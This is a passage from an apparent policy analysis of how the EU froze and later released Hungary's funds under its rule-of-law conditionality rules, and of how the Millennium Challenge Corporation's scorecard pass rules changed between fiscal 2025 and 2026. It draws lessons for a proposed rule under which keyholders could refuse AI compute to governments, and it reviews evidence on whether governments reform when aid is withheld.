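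The new court review of prosecutors' decisions had similar problems. Hungary had promised that when prosecutors or investigators closed a corruption case without charges, an outsider could ask a judge to reopen it and, in some cases, could bring an indictment. Parliament created this procedure and gave it to a specialised court in Budapest. But the law left unclear what a prosecutor had to do after a judge overturned the decision to drop a case. If an outsider tried to bring an indictment, the trial court would first examine the grounds behind closed doors and could stop the case without hearing evidence. It was also unclear whether the procedure covered crimes committed before 2023.

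Hungary had passed the promised laws, so checking only whether it had done so would have missed the faults. The Commission found these faults by working out what would happen if an official refused to cooperate.

In October 2022 Hungary extended the procurement and conflict-of-interest rules to the trusts, but from 1 November it again allowed senior politicians to hold other paid posts, including seats on the trusts' boards.

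Of the 13 Hungarian reforms with steps already due, the Council found serious faults in four and a smaller one in a fifth, and recorded no significant fault in the other eight. Apart from the measure on trusts, it judged the reforms as a package rather than by a simple count, which would have favoured Hungary. It considered three of the four reforms with serious faults central to the package, so a training scheme for small firms, for example, could not make up for rules that let a prosecutor ignore a judge.

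### How 70 percent became 55 percent

The Council suspended €6.3 billion, which was 55 percent of the about €11.5 billion in three programmes for the environment and energy, transport, and regional and urban development. It chose these programmes because Hungary was likely to spend 85 to 90 percent of their funds through public procurement.

| Stage | Share at risk | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
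| Commission's estimate without any reforms | 70% | €8.0 billion |
| Commission's proposal, after Hungary promised reforms | 65% | €7.5 billion |
| Council's decision, after Hungary carried out some of them | 55% | €6.3 billion |

The promises therefore reduced the suspension by about €0.6 billion, and the reforms Hungary carried out reduced it by about €1.2 billion more. It was sensible to give more credit for results than for cooperation. But the Council offered no formula. It called 55 percent a "reasonable approximation" of the risk and referred to the number and significance of the completed reforms, so Hungary could not have worked out beforehand how much money one more reform would save. The European Parliament (2026) thinks the breaches would have justified suspending a larger share.

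The Council imposed a ban on the trusts instead of a percentage suspension. The Commission could not make new funding commitments to them or to the institutions they maintained under any programme it ran directly or through partner bodies. This shut their universities out of new funding from Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research programme. By the summer of 2023 these universities were complaining of losses in the millions of euros, as Telex reported, and the government was paying for substitute programmes. The ban closely matched the finding, but it also hurt students and researchers who had no say over who sat on the boards.

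### Two other holds on Hungarian money

The EU was also withholding money from Hungary through the recovery fund's milestones and the Common Provisions Regulation's conditions on regional ("cohesion") funding.

Hungary had to meet all 27 "super milestones" set by the Council before it could receive any regular payment from the recovery fund. Four aimed to restore judicial independence, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2025). Others repeated the remedial measures from the conditionality case, so the flaws in the Integrity Authority held up the recovery money as well as the €6.3 billion.

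The Charter condition in the Common Provisions Regulation let the Commission press for independent courts without having to prove a link to the budget.

Some of the frozen sums overlap, so adding them together overstates the total. In December 2024, Daniel Freund (2024), a member of the European Parliament, listed €6.3 billion under the conditionality regulation, €10.4 billion in the recovery fund and €11.7 billion under the Common Provisions Regulation. The last figure includes the first, so the total was €22.1 billion, not €28.4 billion. Because of the overlap, Hungary could also meet one set of conditions and still not receive the money.

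### The release of December 2023

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that a Hungarian judicial reform met the Common Provisions Regulation's condition on the courts. This allowed the Commission to pay out about €10.2 billion in cohesion funds over time, but the €6.3 billion stayed frozen.

EU leaders were due to discuss Ukraine the next day, and Hungary's government had already signalled that it would tie its decisions there to its EU money, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). Soon afterwards, Orbán dropped his veto on opening Ukraine's accession process. The European Parliament suspected that the Commission had in effect bought his consent, according to Daniel Freund's *EU Advocate General* (2026). Parliament sued the Commission in early 2024, in a case Freund helped initiate.

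The Commission defended its decision by saying that Hungary had carried out the four parts of the judicial reform and so had met the condition. Some evidence supports this. The reform strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body of judges. The European Commission (2026) noted in its later rule-of-law chapter on Hungary that the council went on using its new powers and in January 2026 publicly defended judges who had come under undue pressure. The Commission also reviewed the conditionality case in the same month as the release and refused to propose lifting the measures. Orbán therefore did not get everything he wanted, though €10 billion may have been enough. The timing shows that the Commission had a motive to be generous, but not whether it would have decided differently at another time.

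The Court can decide the case without settling that question. On 12 February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges, proposed that they annul the release. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises her view that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and authorities are effectively applying them, and that it must show that the country has met each condition. Her opinion does not bind the Court, and Wahl's chronology, which runs to mid-August 2026, lists no judgment in the case. If the Court does annul the release, a government that had no part in the 2023 decision would have to make any repayment.

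### Why only €4.2 billion was left

In the autumn of 2023 Hungary and the Commission seemed close to a full agreement on the remedial measures. By January 2024 the talks had stalled over the trusts. János Bóka, Hungary's minister for EU affairs, said later that year that the government now saw the conditions as a political problem rather than a legal and technical one. At the end of 2024 Hungary asked for a reassessment, but only of the measure on trusts. The Commission refused, listing about a dozen remaining problems.

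Meanwhile the regulation's two-year limit was running. The money suspended for 2022 expired at the end of 2024 and the money for 2023 at the end of 2025. Telex gives the Commission's figures for both losses:

€6.3 billion − €1.04 billion − €1.08 billion = €4.18 billion

This is the €4.2 billion that the Council released in 2026. Hungary got back everything that had not expired, so the difference was expired money rather than a penalty for unfinished reforms.

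The €1.04 billion was the first money that any member state had permanently lost under the regulation. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that a Commission spokeswoman called the loss irrevocable. But Bóka told the Hungarian public that the country had met every condition and that the EU wanted to withhold the money "for political reasons". The economy minister, Márton Nagy, promised that the EU would eventually release all of it. The loss was also hard to see in Hungary because the national budget pays for projects first and the EU reimburses it afterwards, so successful applicants still received their grants.

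### How the freeze ended

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. Magyar took office on 9 May. On 29 May he and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen reached a political agreement to release €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds if Hungary carried out the necessary reforms. Only about €4.2 billion remained frozen under the conditionality regulation, so the €6.4 billion must also have included money held under other rules. The package was worth around 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026).

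Hungary sent the Commission its formal notification of new remedial measures on 9 September. The Commission proposed lifting the suspension on 23 September, and the Council did so on 13 October. The Commission and the Council took 34 days from the notification to lift the measures, compared with 232 days to impose them, but negotiators had already done much of the work over the summer.

The reforms dealt with several of the faults from 2022. Hungary gave the Integrity Authority stronger powers and better access to data, introduced a fuller system of asset declarations, and widened the courts' power to review prosecutors' decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026). It also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán's government had always refused to do. The office can now investigate and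 prosecute crimes against the EU's finances in Hungary, so membership tackles the problem of unwilling national prosecutors more directly than the 2022 law did. The government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungarian universities may have to wait until spring 2027 to rejoin Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, since the necessary agreements take time.

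It is less certain that these laws were already working. In July 2026 the Commission still criticised Hungary's low rate of prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases, but two months later it proposed lifting the measures. Few governments could produce a series of final judgments within five months of taking office. If the EU had insisted on them, Hungary would have lost another year's money at the end of December. The two-year limit put pressure on the Commission as well as on Hungary, because waiting for better evidence would have punished the government that was making the reforms.

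The recovery fund had a stricter deadline. Countries had to meet their milestones by 31 August 2026 and submit payment requests in September. On the day of the deadline, Hungary said it had met all the conditions for the full €10 billion, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). On 20 November, the Commission cleared only part of the payment, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

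### Does the EU reward governments it likes?

Orbán's ministers said throughout that the freeze was political. Tibor Navracsics, who had led the talks for Hungary, argued before the 2026 election that the Commission was waiting for the government to lose. This argument has some force, because the government did lose and most of the obstacles were gone within six months. On 3 June 2026, five days after the deal on the money, Hungary lifted its veto on Ukraine's accession, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession bid* (2026).

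Poland offers a second example. Maurice (2026) points out in *Hungary after Orbán* that the Commission unblocked €137 billion for Poland in 2024 on the basis of an action plan, after an election there had also brought in a government friendlier to Brussels. Hungary had received a reduction of five percentage points for its promises of September 2022. The difference in treatment is large, though the comparison is imperfect because the Polish money was subject to different rules.

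John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who wanted a tougher line on Orbán, made a related criticism in May 2026. They argued that the Commission had moved too quickly with Poland and should pay Hungary only once the new laws had been passed and authorities were applying them. The former Hungarian government and two of its best-known critics thus agree that the Commission relaxes its standard for governments it trusts.

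The main reply is that the conditions for the €6.3 billion were specific and that Orbán's government had proposed them itself. It could have fixed the Integrity Authority or taken politicians off the trusts' boards at any time, and the Commission had explained what was wrong. Magyar's government changed the relevant laws before the Council released that money. The Commission also released €10.2 billion to Orbán despite disliking him, and cleared only part of the recovery payment to Magyar, whom it liked. However, the €10.2 billion release also fits the suspicion that a hostile government can get money by threatening a veto.

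A defender of the Commission could add that some governments' promises deserve more trust than others'. An assessor has good reason to wait for results from a government that has spent a decade weakening the courts, and may be right to release money sooner to one that has just won an election by promising to restore them. This is reasonable, but the assessor is then judging intentions, and people will disagree about those along political lines.

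Magyar's constitutional changes show how hard it is to avoid such judgments. In July 2026 his two-thirds majority ended the president's term early and brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which cut short four judges' terms. Orbán's government had also used an age limit to remove judges, and the EU's highest court had condemned it. Unlike Orbán's measure, the new amendment also restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to elect its own president. A rule triggered whenever a government shortened judges' terms would have applied to both cases, so an assessor who wants to treat them differently has to look at what each government was doing to the courts as a whole.

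On the evidence, the objection is weak against the 2022 suspension, which rested on years of audits and specific faults in particular laws, but stronger against the releases. The Council explained its freeze of €6.3 billion in 65 numbered paragraphs of a published decision, while eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes that the Commission never published its 2023 decision to release €10.2 billion. If the Court follows Ćapeta, the Commission will have to show for each condition why it is paying, and outsiders will be able to compare its demands on different governments.

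## How the Millennium Challenge Corporation decides who passes its scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) puts about a hundred countries through the same 22 tests every year and publishes the results, whereas the European Commission relied on years of audits to build its case against Hungary. MCC's process is closer than the EU's to a rule that would bind keyholders to a published score. MCC also changed its pass rule in October 2025, which shows how results can change when the organization that controls a trigger rewrites it.

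### The annual cycle

MCC first lists the countries it may consider. Its *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 31 August, names 91 candidates, all with a national income of no more than $8,105 per person. It also names 13 countries that meet the income limit but are barred by US law from economic aid. Five of them (Burkina Faso, Burma, Mali, Niger and Sudan) fall under a restriction on aid after military coups. Zimbabwe's central government cannot receive most aid until the US Secretary of State certifies that the government has restored the rule of law.

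These legal bars are external triggers that don't depend on a score, but someone still has to apply them. Soldiers seized power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, yet both countries are on the list of candidates, with a footnote that each is a candidate only "to the extent it is deemed to be consistent with law".

Next, MCC publishes the criteria for the year. For fiscal 2026, the US budget year that began in October 2025, it issued them on 3 October and then took public comments for 30 days. The scorecards follow in the autumn. According to MCC's *Selection Process*, the board then selects countries, typically in December. A selected country can develop a "compact", MCC's main type of grant agreement.

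For fiscal 2026, the board met 75 days after MCC published the criteria, and many of the governance scores described conditions in 2023. A government that read the new rule in October could not improve those scores by December. It could only try to improve its scores for a later year, and the rule might change before then.

### Where the governance scores come from

The scorecard groups 22 indicators into three categories: Ruling Justly (six), Encouraging Economic Freedom (ten) and Investing in People (six). The economic and social indicators cover matters such as inflation, trade policy, child health and girls' education. The table shows the six Ruling Justly indicators, based on MCC's (2025) guide to the fiscal 2026 scorecard.

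| Ruling Justly indicator | Source | Score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Corruption | Worldwide Governance Indicators | Above the income group's median |
| Government Accountability | TRACE Bribery Risk Matrix and Bertelsmann Transformation Index | Above 17 of 40 |
| Personal Freedom | Worldwide Governance Indicators ("Voice and Accountability") | Above 25 of 60 |
| Government Effectiveness | Worldwide Governance Indicators | Above the median |
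| Rule of Law | Worldwide Governance Indicators | Above the median |
| Freedom of Information | Measures of press freedom, information laws and internet shutdowns | Above the median |

The World Bank and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, produce the Worldwide Governance Indicators by combining surveys and expert ratings from many organisations. TRACE is an anti-bribery business association. Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation publishes the Transformation Index, in which experts assess countries' political and economic systems.

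Four of the six governance indicators, including two of the three that MCC uses for its hard hurdles, therefore depend on one World Bank dataset. A change in the Bank's method could shift all four at once.

### Passing by the median and passing by a fixed score

On most indicators, a country passes only if it scores above the median for its income group. MCC uses groups because richer countries tend to score better. In fiscal 2026 there were 46 countries with incomes of up to $2,155 per person, 30 with incomes from $2,156 to $4,495, and 29 with incomes from $4,496 to $7,855.

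A country that passes a median test one year can fail it the next even if its own score stays the same. Suppose five countries score −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 for control of corruption. The median is −0.4, so the country at −0.2 passes. The next year, the countries at −0.6 and −0.4 improve to −0.15 and −0.1. The median rises to −0.15, so the country at −0.2 fails.

Moving between income groups can have the same effect. In fiscal 2025 the lowest group went up to $2,165 per person, so a country with an income of $2,160 would have belonged to it. A year later, the same income would have put that country in the middle group, where it would have competed with richer countries.

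The median also falls when other countries get worse, so a government that weakens its courts may still pass if its peers weaken theirs faster. MCC makes scorecards even for countries that US law bars from aid, and the lowest income group includes North Korea, Afghanistan and Syria. Where such countries have data, their low scores make it easier for the other countries in the group to pass.

A median test suits an agency with limited money that wants to find the better-governed half of a group. It would be a poor rule for deciding which governments to refuse AI compute, because about half would fail every year however well they behaved, and a worldwide decline in democracy would not increase the number that failed.

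When an indicator has a fixed passing score, every country could pass it or none could. MCC used fixed scores for three indicators in fiscal 2026. To pass, a country needed inflation of 15 percent or less, a Personal Freedom score above 25, and a Government Accountability score above 17.

### The rules for 2025 and 2026

MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) and MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) set different conditions for passing:

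| Condition | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators passed | At least 10 of 20 | At least 11 of 22 |
| Spread across categories | At least one pass in each | None required |
| Hard hurdle on rights | Political Rights or Civil Liberties | Personal Freedom |
| Hard hurdle on corruption | Control of Corruption | Control of Corruption or Government Accountability |

Under both the 2025 and 2026 rules, a country has to pass at least half the indicators. The important change is to the hard hurdles. In 2025 a country had to pass on corruption and on at least one of two tests of rights. In 2026 it had to pass on personal freedom and on either corruption or accountability.

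If Personal Freedom were just a new name for Civil Liberties, and Government Accountability a new name for Political Rights, the new hurdles would change the result for only two kinds of country. A country that passed both rights tests but failed on corruption would now pass the scorecard. One that passed on corruption and political rights but failed on civil liberties would now fail it. MCC would therefore have loosened its rule on corruption and tightened its rule on freedom.

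MCC changed the indicators' data as well as their names. The old indicators were ratings by Freedom House, a US research and advocacy group, which gives up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. MCC kept the respective pass marks of 17 and 25 and converted different data to the old scales. In describing the conversion, MCC calls the old ratings only "the former data source".

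For Personal Freedom, MCC takes the World Bank's Voice and Accountability score, *V*, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5:

Personal Freedom = 16.164 × *V* + 37.237

A country therefore needs a *V* above about −0.76 to pass. Freedom House's ratings still somewhat affect the result, because they are one of the World Bank's many sources.

Government Accountability is the average of two converted scores. *T* is the TRACE score, from 0 for the lowest bribery risk to 100 for the highest, and *B* is the Bertelsmann score for political transformation, out of 10:

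Converted TRACE = 49.784 − 0.525 × *T*

Converted Bertelsmann = 5.483 × *B* − 11.503

MCC found these formulas by linear regression, fitting the straight line that best predicted the old ratings from the new data. The old and new scores therefore match on average, but an individual country's two scores can fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

The averaging also lets low bribery risk make up for weak democracy. A country with a Bertelsmann score of 4 gets 10.4 points on the converted scale, well short of 17. If it also has a TRACE score of 45, which converts to 26.2 points, its average is 18.3 and it passes. If only one of the two sources covers a country, MCC uses that source alone, so a measure of bribery risk could replace a judgement about elections.

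The new rule also lets a country pass while failing four of the six governance indicators, including Rule of Law. Liberia appears to have passed despite failing Rule of Law, though it failed fewer than four governance indicators. According to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), it passed 12 of 22 indicators, including Personal Freedom and Control of Corruption. The article lists ten weak areas, matching the number of indicators Liberia failed, and includes the rule of law among them. A pass alone therefore doesn't show that a country's courts are sound, and anyone citing it for that purpose would need to check the Rule of Law indicator separately.

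MCC seems to have kept the same rule for fiscal 2027. allAfrica described the rule in the same terms in November 2026, although it labelled the scorecard fiscal 2026. *Honduras espera decisión de la Cuenta del Milenio en diciembre* (Sarmiento, 2026) reported that Honduras's fiscal 2027 scorecard had 22 indicators in the same three categories.

### One country under both rulebooks

Take an invented country, Ostavia, with an income of $3,000 per person. Nothing about its government changes between the two years.

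| Test | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators passed | 11 of 20, with some in each category: pass | 12 of 22: pass |
| Rights | Political Rights 22, Civil Liberties 34: pass | *V* of −0.20, so Personal Freedom is 34.0: pass |
| Control of Corruption | −0.48 against a median of −0.40: fail | Still 0.08 below the median: fail |
| Alternative to the corruption test | None | *T* of 50 and *B* of 6, so Government Accountability is 22.5: pass |
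| Scorecard | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The actual median for Ostavia's income group in fiscal 2025 was −0.40. Ostavia is as corrupt relative to its peers as it was before, but MCC no longer requires it to do better.

Honduras looks like a real example of the Ostavia case. *Honduras aprueba 14 de 22 indicadores de la MCC* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the country passed 14 of 22 indicators on its latest scorecard but failed Control of Corruption. Under the 2025 rule, that one failure would have excluded it. Sarmiento reported that the finance minister now says Honduras is eligible for consideration. If so, it must have cleared the hurdle through Government Accountability. The minister also acknowledged that Honduras had done badly on corruption under several governments. Honduras received a $215 million compact in 2005 and has never won a second.

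MCC could make this change without a new law because the Millennium Challenge Act lists broad criteria, such as combating corruption and promoting political pluralism, and MCC chooses the indicators and pass marks that represent them. MCC can therefore change which countries pass even if no country changes its conduct.

The donor controls MCC's rule, and the governments being scored cannot amend it. A compute rule could be more vulnerable, because the government whose orders the keyholders must check might also be able to choose the assessor or move the threshold. It could then pass the test by changing the rule.

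### The case for the change and the case against it

MCC gave only general reasons for revising its indicators. It says that it reviews them routinely to keep them relevant, effective and transparent, and that it wants the best available data and "continued alignment with statutory principles and administration priorities". It defends the Personal Freedom hurdle as an incentive to reform and a recognition of the link between freedom and prosperity. It says the combined hurdle on corruption and accountability helps it work with countries committed to fighting corruption and to transparent government.

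The new rule has some merit. A government that holds competitive elections but jails journalists could have passed the old hurdle on Political Rights alone, and the new Personal Freedom hurdle makes it harder for such a government to pass. The World Bank's score also draws on up to 22 sources, so it depends less on the judgement of a single organisation.

MCC itself made the best argument against the change a year earlier. In the 2025 criteria, it called corruption "an unacceptable tax on economic growth" and said that requiring countries to pass the corruption indicator gave them a reason to show a clear commitment to controlling it. MCC repeated the phrase in the 2026 criteria but made the indicator optional for a country that passes Government Accountability. It did not explain why its argument for a compulsory test no longer held.

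It also removed some of the emphasis on democracy. In 2025 the rights hurdle was called "Democratic Rights", and MCC described it as a democratic incentive. The statute still requires MCC to consider just and democratic governance, but no hard hurdle now tests only political rights or elections.

The Congressional Research Service's complaint that the "America First" criterion has no basis in statute is harder to make against the pass rule. MCC lists five indicators under the statutory duty to consider whether a country combats corruption, and Government Accountability is one of them, so the change to the pass rule is probably lawful. But MCC replaced the indicators and rewrote the hurdles in the same year, so a country's move from fail to pass between 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of any change in its government.

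### How MCC measures corruption

The Control of Corruption indicator covers petty bribery, corruption among senior politicians, and the capture of the state by private interests. The World Bank and Brookings compile it from up to 24 assessments and surveys, including household surveys such as Afrobarometer, business risk ratings, the World Bank's own assessments and V-Dem's corruption index. They combine whichever sources cover a country and give more weight to those they estimate to be more precise, so the scores of two countries in the same income group may come from different sets of sources.

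MCC then subtracts the group's median from each score, so that zero becomes the pass mark. In fiscal 2025, Bhutan scored 1.53 in a group with a median of −0.40, so its scorecard showed 1.93. The margin of error doesn't change the result for a country that far from the median.

Measurement error makes a large difference to Ostavia, which scored −0.08. The World Bank publishes a standard error with each score, which indicates how far the estimate may be from the true value. Suppose Ostavia's standard error is 0.15, a plausible size for this indicator. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the median is exact, there is about a 30 percent chance that Ostavia's true score is above the median. MCC would still record a fail, just as it would for a country at −1.5.

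The World Bank and Brookings also revise past scores slightly each year. A country that narrowly failed may later turn out to have been above the median, but by then the board has made its selection.

The uncertainty is an argument for the 2026 rule, though not one that MCC made. Under the 2025 rule, a difference too small to measure reliably could exclude a country that did well on everything else. A second route to passing reduces that risk, but it also makes wrongful passes more likely. If a country sits exactly on the pass mark of two tests with independent errors, it has a 50 percent chance of passing each one and a 75 percent chance of passing at least one. The real figure would be lower than 75 percent because the errors are not independent. For instance, the Bertelsmann index contributes to both Control of Corruption and Government Accountability.

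MCC could have dealt with the uncertainty more directly by keeping the compulsory test but reviewing countries near the median more closely. A similar band around the threshold in a compute rule would prevent a difference of a few hundredths from deciding whether a government can run its systems.

The delay in the data is a more serious problem for catching a power grab. The fiscal 2026 corruption scores, which the board used in December 2025, largely reflect conditions in 2023. If a government had taken control of its anti-corruption agency in early 2024, the board would still have used its old score.

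### What the board decides for itself

In both years' criteria, MCC acknowledged these weaknesses: data can lag behind events, and numbers leave out detail. It said that the board would use its judgement, and in 2025 it added that the board had declined to select some countries that passed their scorecards.

The scope for judgement seems to have grown. MCC called the indicators the "predominant basis" for selection in its 2025 criteria and "a key factor" in its 2026 criteria. It also changed the list of people the board consults when a country passes only one of the two indicators in a hurdle. The 2025 list included local and international experts from civil society, while the 2026 list names US embassy officials, other parts of the US government and "other experts". In 2025 the board typically looked beyond the scorecard at democratic and human rights, among other subjects. MCC's examples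 of such subjects for 2026 include supply chains, opportunities for US business, corruption and the rule of law.

On 17 December 2025 the board selected one of the 88 candidates, Ecuador, to develop a new compact. MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's strong scorecard, its willingness to reform, its low foreign investment and the chance to strengthen US partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. The board chose Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programs, which help countries that do not yet meet the requirements for a compact. Many other countries must have passed their scorecards and received nothing new, since about half the countries in a group pass any median test.

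MCC says that its board "will not consider" a country for a compact if it fails the Personal Freedom hurdle. This is the closest MCC comes to an automatic trigger, and it applies only to countries that do not yet have compact funding.

### Suspending a grant that already exists

MCC decides separately whether to take away an existing grant. According to its report on the 2026 selection, MCC can apply its suspension and termination policy if a partner country shows a "significant policy reversal". No score defines such a reversal, and a failed scorecard does not by itself stop payments.

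Most of the best-known cases of MCC suspending or ending assistance followed coups, which can be recognised without a democracy index. In March 2009 Andry Rajoelina took power in Madagascar with the army's support, and in May MCC's board voted to end a $110 million compact. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, and MCC terminated a $461 million compact that was already due to finish that September. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, MCC suspended its assistance, including preparations for a $302 million transport compact.

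Tanzania in 2016 is a more useful precedent because its government was elected. The authorities annulled an election in Zanzibar, the country's semi-autonomous islands, and held a new one on 20 March, which the main opposition party boycotted. They had also arrested people under a new cybercrime law. On 28 March, eight days after the vote, MCC's board suspended work on a planned second compact worth about $473 million. The EU took 386 days from its first questions to suspend Hungary's funds. MCC had an easier task because it did not need a qualified majority of EU governments and had not yet signed the compact. But it could move so quickly only because it responded to particular events, as the data for 2016 did not yet exist.

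A keyholder's refusal is more like suspending a country than selecting one, because it takes away something the government already uses. MCC has used scorecards for more than twenty years, but it leaves decisions about suspension to people who look at what has happened.

MCC nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, moved to wind down most of its programmes. The agency survived and was publishing new criteria by October. In the meantime, governments that had worked for years to qualify for a compact spent months not knowing whether any funding would be available.

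## Whether governments change course when money is withheld

The MCC says its scorecard leads governments to reform so that they can qualify for grants, and calls this the "MCC Effect". The claim is hard to test because governments that already want to reform are more likely to seek the money, and the money goes to countries that have reformed. Recipients would therefore look better governed than other countries even if the grants had not influenced any government's decisions. A useful study has to estimate what governments would have done without the offer of money.

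### Evidence for an MCC effect

Zajonc and Johnson (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, made the first systematic attempt to measure whether governments reformed to qualify for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency. They compared potential recipients with countries above the MCC's income limit, before and after the agency's creation. Allowing for general trends, potential recipients improved 25 percent more indicators once the MCC existed, for example ten instead of eight. But the data ended in 2004, the MCC's first year, and according to USAID OIG (2018), a US government watchdog, the researchers did not consider their results conclusive. They also found no effect on corruption, the one test that every country then had to pass.

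In *Does Conditionality Work?* (a 2011 working paper, published as a journal article in 2012), Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher studied corruption over a longer period in 62 countries that were poor enough to qualify in 2004. They expected the strongest response from the 14 that scored a little below the median on control of corruption, because these countries had a realistic chance of passing. President George W. Bush announced the MCC in 2002. The table shows the average change in each group's score, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

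| Period | 14 countries a little below the median | 48 other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 2002–2004 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 2004–2006 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2006–2008 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the groups in a later period minus the difference in 2000–2002. For 2002–2004 this gives 0.12 − (−0.16) = 0.28, or 0.27 without rounding. The estimate then falls to 0.20 and, by 2006–2008, to 0.14. This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the 14 countries were doing no better than the rest, and all of the 0.14 comes from how badly they had done before 2002.

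The researchers think the incentive faded because the MCC was slow and had less money than Bush had promised. He had spoken of $5 billion a year, but the agency's 2010 budget was $1.1 billion.

The early result could also be a rebound. Öhler and colleagues grouped countries by their 2002 scores, so a country that had an unusually bad year could have landed among the 14 and then recovered without any reform. They ran the same test on years before the MCC existed and found no effect, which makes a rebound less likely. But the group is small, and leaving out the Solomon Islands lowers the estimated effect over four years from 0.36 to 0.24. An Australian-led mission arrived there in 2003 to end years of armed conflict, which probably did more for the country's score than the prospect of American aid.

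Countries far below the median hardly responded, and those just above it did not seem to respond either, although they could lose eligibility if others overtook them. Öhler and colleagues suggest that these governments doubted the MCC would take eligibility away. Later events gave them some reason for doubt. After soldiers overthrew Honduras's president in June 2009, the MCC let most of its work there continue, as Parks (2013) noted in *Brokering Development Policy Change*. The best evidence for an MCC effect therefore comes from governments hoping to win new money, while an external trigger usually threatens something a government already has.

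### Which reforms governments made

Bradley Parks, a former MCC official, had researchers search public sources for reforms that governments had planned or carried out to meet the MCC's criteria. They found 1,066 between 2004 and 2010. The table gives the totals for eight of the 17 indicators.

| Indicator | Policy responses |
|---|---|
| Control of Corruption | 229 |
| Business Start-Up | 170 |
| Immunization Rates | 75 |
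| Girls' Primary Education Completion Rate | 74 |
| Rule of Law | 64 |
| Political Rights | 28 |
| Voice and Accountability | 25 |
| Civil Liberties | 22 |

The last three indicators, which cover political freedom, drew only 7 percent of the responses. Parks argues that governments prefer indicators they can understand and change quickly. By one estimate he cites, a finance minister in a developing country stays in office for less than two years on average. In that time a minister can cut the days needed to register a company, but may not know which law would raise the country's Rule of Law score. Control of Corruption is just as difficult to influence, yet it drew the most responses, very likely because it was a hard hurdle.

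In those years a government could qualify without improving political rights, so we can't infer from the low count how governments would have responded to the compulsory test of rights that the MCC introduced later. There is still good reason to expect resistance, because a ruler who holds a fair election risks losing office, unlike one who shortens a registration form.

Parks and Rice also surveyed 640 officials and development practitioners in 100 countries for *Does the "MCC Effect" Exist?* (2013). Respondents saw an effect, but more on corruption and fiscal policy than on democracy. They all knew the MCC, however, and people who work with a scorecard may overrate its importance. In a 2015 survey sent to a much broader group, the MCC's scorecard ranked 89th for influence among 101 outside assessments. The Center for Global Development's *A Dive into New Data on "the MCC Effect"* (2015)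 pointed out that only about a tenth of those approached answered the main questions. It also suggested that a scorecard may need to reach only a few people with the power to push reforms through.

A newer analysis by Parks and Caroline Davis supports that suggestion. They found an MCC effect on reform in 45 of 118 countries, according to Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform*. The effect was stronger where the president or prime minister had shown interest in qualifying, and where a team of technocrats had the authority to make disruptive changes. The money seems to have helped officials who already wanted reform overcome their opponents. Governments that usually voted with the United States at the United Nations reformed less, perhaps because they expected American aid anyway.

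### Hungary and Poland under the freeze

The EU's record is harder to analyse because it covers two countries, and the government lost an election in both. The freeze may have pushed the old governments into reform. It may also have helped voters to remove them, or those governments may have lost for other reasons.

Both governments changed some laws while the EU was withholding money, but the changes did not fully fix the problems, as the Centre for European Reform's *Freezing EU funds* (2025) noted. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government created an anti-corruption authority in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks after the Commission had proposed a suspension. It is unlikely to have done so then without billions of euros at stake. But the law had the gaps that the Council later criticised, and the government kept politicians on the boards of the university trusts. Its judicial reform of 2023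 had more lasting results, and the Commission released €10.2 billion in return.

Orbán could also get money without making reforms. *Unfreezing Funds* cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2025 that the Commission planned to release €550 million to secure Hungary's support for sanctions on Russian energy. A government has less reason to give up control of the courts if it can get money by trading its veto.

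In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) lost power after the October 2023 election. The Commission unblocked €137 billion in 2024 based on the new government's action plan. *Money for Nothing (2025)* argues that the EU gave in to pressure and released all of Poland's funds, and most of Hungary's, before either country had made meaningful changes. The Polish case does not show that withholding money produces reform, because the EU released the funds after a change of government and a set of promises.

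Releasing money in return for promised reforms has a poor record elsewhere. Öhler and colleagues recount that Kenya agreed to agricultural reform four times in 15 years and went back on the agreement each time after receiving the aid. Poland's new government, which had campaigned against its predecessor's record, was more likely to keep its promises, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes sincere promises from insincere ones.

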